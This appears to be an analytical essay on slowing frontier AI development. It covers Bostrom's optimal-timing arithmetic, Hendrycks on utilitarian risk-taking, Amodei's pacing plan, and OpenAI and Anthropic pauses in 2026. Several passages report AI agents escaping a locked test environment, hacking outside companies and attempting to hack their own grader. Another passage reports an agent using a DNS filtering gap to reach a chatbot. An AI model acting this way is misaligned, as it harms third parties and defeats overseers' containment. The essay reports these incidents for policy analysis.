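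The limits Leo XIV writes about are mostly human ones, such as illness, old age and failure. He believes that people often grow through them, because they learn compassion and find that they need one another. He fears that a culture which treats every weakness as a fault to correct will come to see some lives as less worthy. His argument resembles Michael Sandel's case for seeing life as a gift, and it has the same difficulty. Leo XIV accepts that relieving suffering is right, so he does not object to curing Alzheimer's disease, and a patient who might live to see the cure has a good reason to want it quickly.

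### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against delay is that people whom superintelligence might save will die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. He therefore thinks that building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a dangerous operation for heart disease that would otherwise be fatal.

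He considers only the interests of people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

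That comparison is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. If people can wait, they should keep waiting as long as each extra year lowers the risk of dying from AI by more than the risk of dying from ordinary causes during that year. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is short if safety research goes very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

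Suppose, as a simplified example, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today and halves every year. The table shows a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, for two yearly risks of dying from other causes.

| Years of delay | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Chance of survival if 2.5% die each year | Chance of survival if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
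| 1 | 10% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 87.6% | 95.7% |

Bostrom derives his death rate from an average of 40 years left to live, and at that rate the best delay is about three years. Carlsmith thinks the rate is too high and uses a lower one, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, which makes the best delay about four years. Carlsmith's rate is better for a short delay, because most people will die in old age and few will die in the next year or two.

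Bostrom's paper is therefore a much better argument against a ban or a delay of several decades than against a pause of a few years. In many of his models the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom nevertheless counts Bostrom among those arguing for acceleration, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

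The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient risks only his own life and can refuse, but a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life. An 85-year-old might gladly accept odds that a healthy child's parents would reject. Hans Jonas thought people could stake everything to prevent the greatest evil, and Bostrom could say that the death of everyone now alive is such an evil. Jonas would have answered that humanity continues when individuals die but would not survive if superintelligence went wrong.

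Whether future generations count makes the largest difference to the result. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely and future people count. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it omitted this point of view and other important factors. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people a glaring moral omission. But he notes that civilisation faces other risks while it waits, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. He puts these at about 0.1 per cent a year, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile for civilisation as a whole. He thinks that would be easy for at least the first few years.

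### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, thinks that utilitarianism also makes some people in the industry too willing to gamble. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Many utilitarians want to increase total happiness and do not mind whose it is. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommends the article to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and says they need an answer to it.

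This belief could change the better choice in the two-country example, where extinction had a value of 0. Suppose instead that AI would outlive humanity and be happy, and that someone values such a future at *v*. If the rival holds back, rushing is now worth 50 + 0.5*v*, and holding back is worth 54 + 0.1*v*. Rushing is better if *v* is more than 10, a tenth of the value of the country's own world order. A person could therefore choose to rush even if they preferred people to happy machines.

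Utilitarians do not have to reason this way. An AI that escaped human control might not be happy, or might not feel anything at all, and Leo XIV denies that AI systems feel joy or pain. Someone who expects a vast and happy future also has a strong reason to wait, since a few years' delay would give up very little of that future, while a bad start could lose all of it. The alarming conclusion does not prove utilitarianism false, but Hendrycks's warning does not depend on whether the theory is true. If a few people at AI companies believed that human extinction might be an acceptable sacrifice, everyone else would have good reason to keep them from making the decision.

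Bostrom's calculation favours speed for nearly the opposite reason, because it gives no weight to future minds of any kind. The case for a longer delay is strongest for people who care about future humans and do not see AI as a substitute for them.

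## What AI companies and governments did in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

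That month about 1,300 employees of the main Western AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means slowing AI's improvement without halting it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that chief scientists and company founders were among them.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made his own call for pacing on 12 September. In January he had still thought that slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind.

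Amodei's first reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He says it has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and fears that progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. His second reason is the Hugging Face incident. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own.

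His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

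Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what its rivals did. This step lets others see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, although it doesn't directly slow anything. Being able to check matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would choose to slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter asked for one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

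This argument works well for laboratory research but less well for institutions. Governments also need time to train inspectors, write standards and negotiate with one another, and they could have started before the models became dangerous. Waiting also made stopping more expensive. The biologists who met at Asilomar had no companies at stake, whereas Amodei published his plan when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

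### Agreement within a day

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026) adds in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage gave OpenAI another reason to welcome a pause.

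President Trump did not agree. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a company that only wants assurance is in a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is sincere, the obstacle is mistrust, which inspectors can reduce. However, the developer has given up nothing so far by saying this, and a company that intended to cheat could say it too.

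Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race. Callicles thought people praise restraint because they are too weak to win, but this praise came from the company in the lead. That makes it more credible in one way, though a slowdown that applies equally to everyone also protects the leader.

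In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also attacks Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator whom a company invites in can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that the proposed measures address the danger Amodei describes. He also reports Anthropic's argument that if one company paused alone, it would only change which company is in front. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial motive for pacing, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to attract investors.

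### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI went further than Anthropic in one respect by pausing some of its training. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

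The next halt followed a smaller escape on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how an agent with a research task tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. Norbert Wiener had feared that operators would notice a machine's mistake too late, and although these operators noticed quickly, the agent had already reached the chatbot.

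OpenAI's training already penalised such escapes, but not enough to prevent them. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. It also stopped evaluating its newest models and stopped letting them use tools, though customers could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

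The halt ended on 1 October, after 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed:

- Its most advanced training no longer has live access to the internet.
- Its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.
- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must make an evidence-based case that a model is safe, and a review must take place before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

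These are real improvements, and OpenAI gave up training time to make them. This was a moratorium in the proper sense, but OpenAI alone decided whether it had met the condition for resuming. The Berg letter had left that decision to an international meeting. OpenAI's halts also came after accidents, whereas pacing is supposed to give a company time to find such gaps before an agent does.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

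Anthropic announced a delay, although no accident had caused it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

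Anthropic also took several steps before any law required them. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

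In the most novel step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

A 14-day wait sets a company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days. For a 14-day wait, that is about 1.3 days if the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, and 7 days if it makes research twice as fast. The rule therefore matters little while each model is only slightly better at research than the last. It matters more in the runaway case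 that Amodei fears, but even then the delay can't exceed 14 days per generation.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) uses that maximum to calculate that if people lose control after six more generations, the waits will have delayed the loss by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

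Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from a model of how AI might speed up its own development. They assume that the company applies the wait throughout that period, and are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
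| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing the pretraining has much less effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland's model suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. He supports the waiting period but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

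Amodei answers such critics with what he calls a race to the top. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. One company's restraint could plausibly spread this way without an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence to lead, which encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not ahead.

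### The stock market listing

Karpf had complained that Amodei was worried about AI but not enough to delay selling shares. Altman did say safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November with the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

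A stock market listing need not force a company to hurry. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. The founders control most other votes. Guardini's saintly director had to fear that shareholders would replace him, but Anthropic's new shareholders cannot replace its leaders. They can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and reward staff.

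AI shares had fallen after Amodei's first essay, but Anthropic's were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day he published the second. Investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they may have thought the delay too short to matter.

### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to hold back a product usually do so to raise prices, and American law treats such agreements harshly. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action might deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help.

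On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed with one another, not just that their leaders said similar things in public.

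Whatever the court decides, a company that slows down alone is legally safe but may lose customers to its rivals. If it arranges for its rivals to slow down too, it avoids that loss but risks an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that slowed every company would avoid the problem, because complying with the same law does not count as conspiring.

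### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The American government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. In late September Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

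The accord now has deadlines. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. Still, the deadlines make it easier to check whether the six companies have kept their promises.

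The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta accepted auditors under the accord, so their absence matters less for testing. The absence of the United States and China is more important because Amodei's third step depends on them.

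Neither the published deadlines nor the promises require a company to delay or slow the training of its next model. They could make a later limit on the pace of training easier to enforce, since auditors and incident reports would give a government some of the information it needs.

### Whether the pace changed

The available measures show no slowdown by the end of November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and now has staff working inside Anthropic, estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached as much as 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

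Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. Its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record within days.

These measures are far too coarse to detect most of what the companies have promised. The table shows how much a delay would shorten the longest task, assuming that its length doubles every 3.6 months and would be 27 hours without the delay.

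| Delay in progress | Longest task (hours) |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 3 days | 26.5 |
| 14 days | 24.7 |
| 6 weeks | 20.7 |
| 90 days | 15.3 |
| 1 year | 2.7 |

The difference between 27 and 24.7 hours is much smaller than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates for single models. A year's delay would be unmistakable, but nobody in the industry has offered to delay that long.

Computing power is not a reliable guide either. On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A law that covered only larger training runs would not have applied to them.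 Postponing one run achieves so little partly because researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting how much of it companies use for experiments might do more than limiting the size of a single run.

Scores from November also can't show whether Amodei's September essay changed anything. Companies plan and train models months before releasing them, so the record scores mostly reflect earlier decisions. The run that Anthropic postponed to January will not produce a public model until 2027. Even then, a gap between releases could be misleading, because a company that holds back finished models looks slower from outside, while its researchers may be using those models to build the next ones. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly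 twice as fast with AI's help. An evaluator inside the company can discover this kind of fact, which isn't visible in public test scores.
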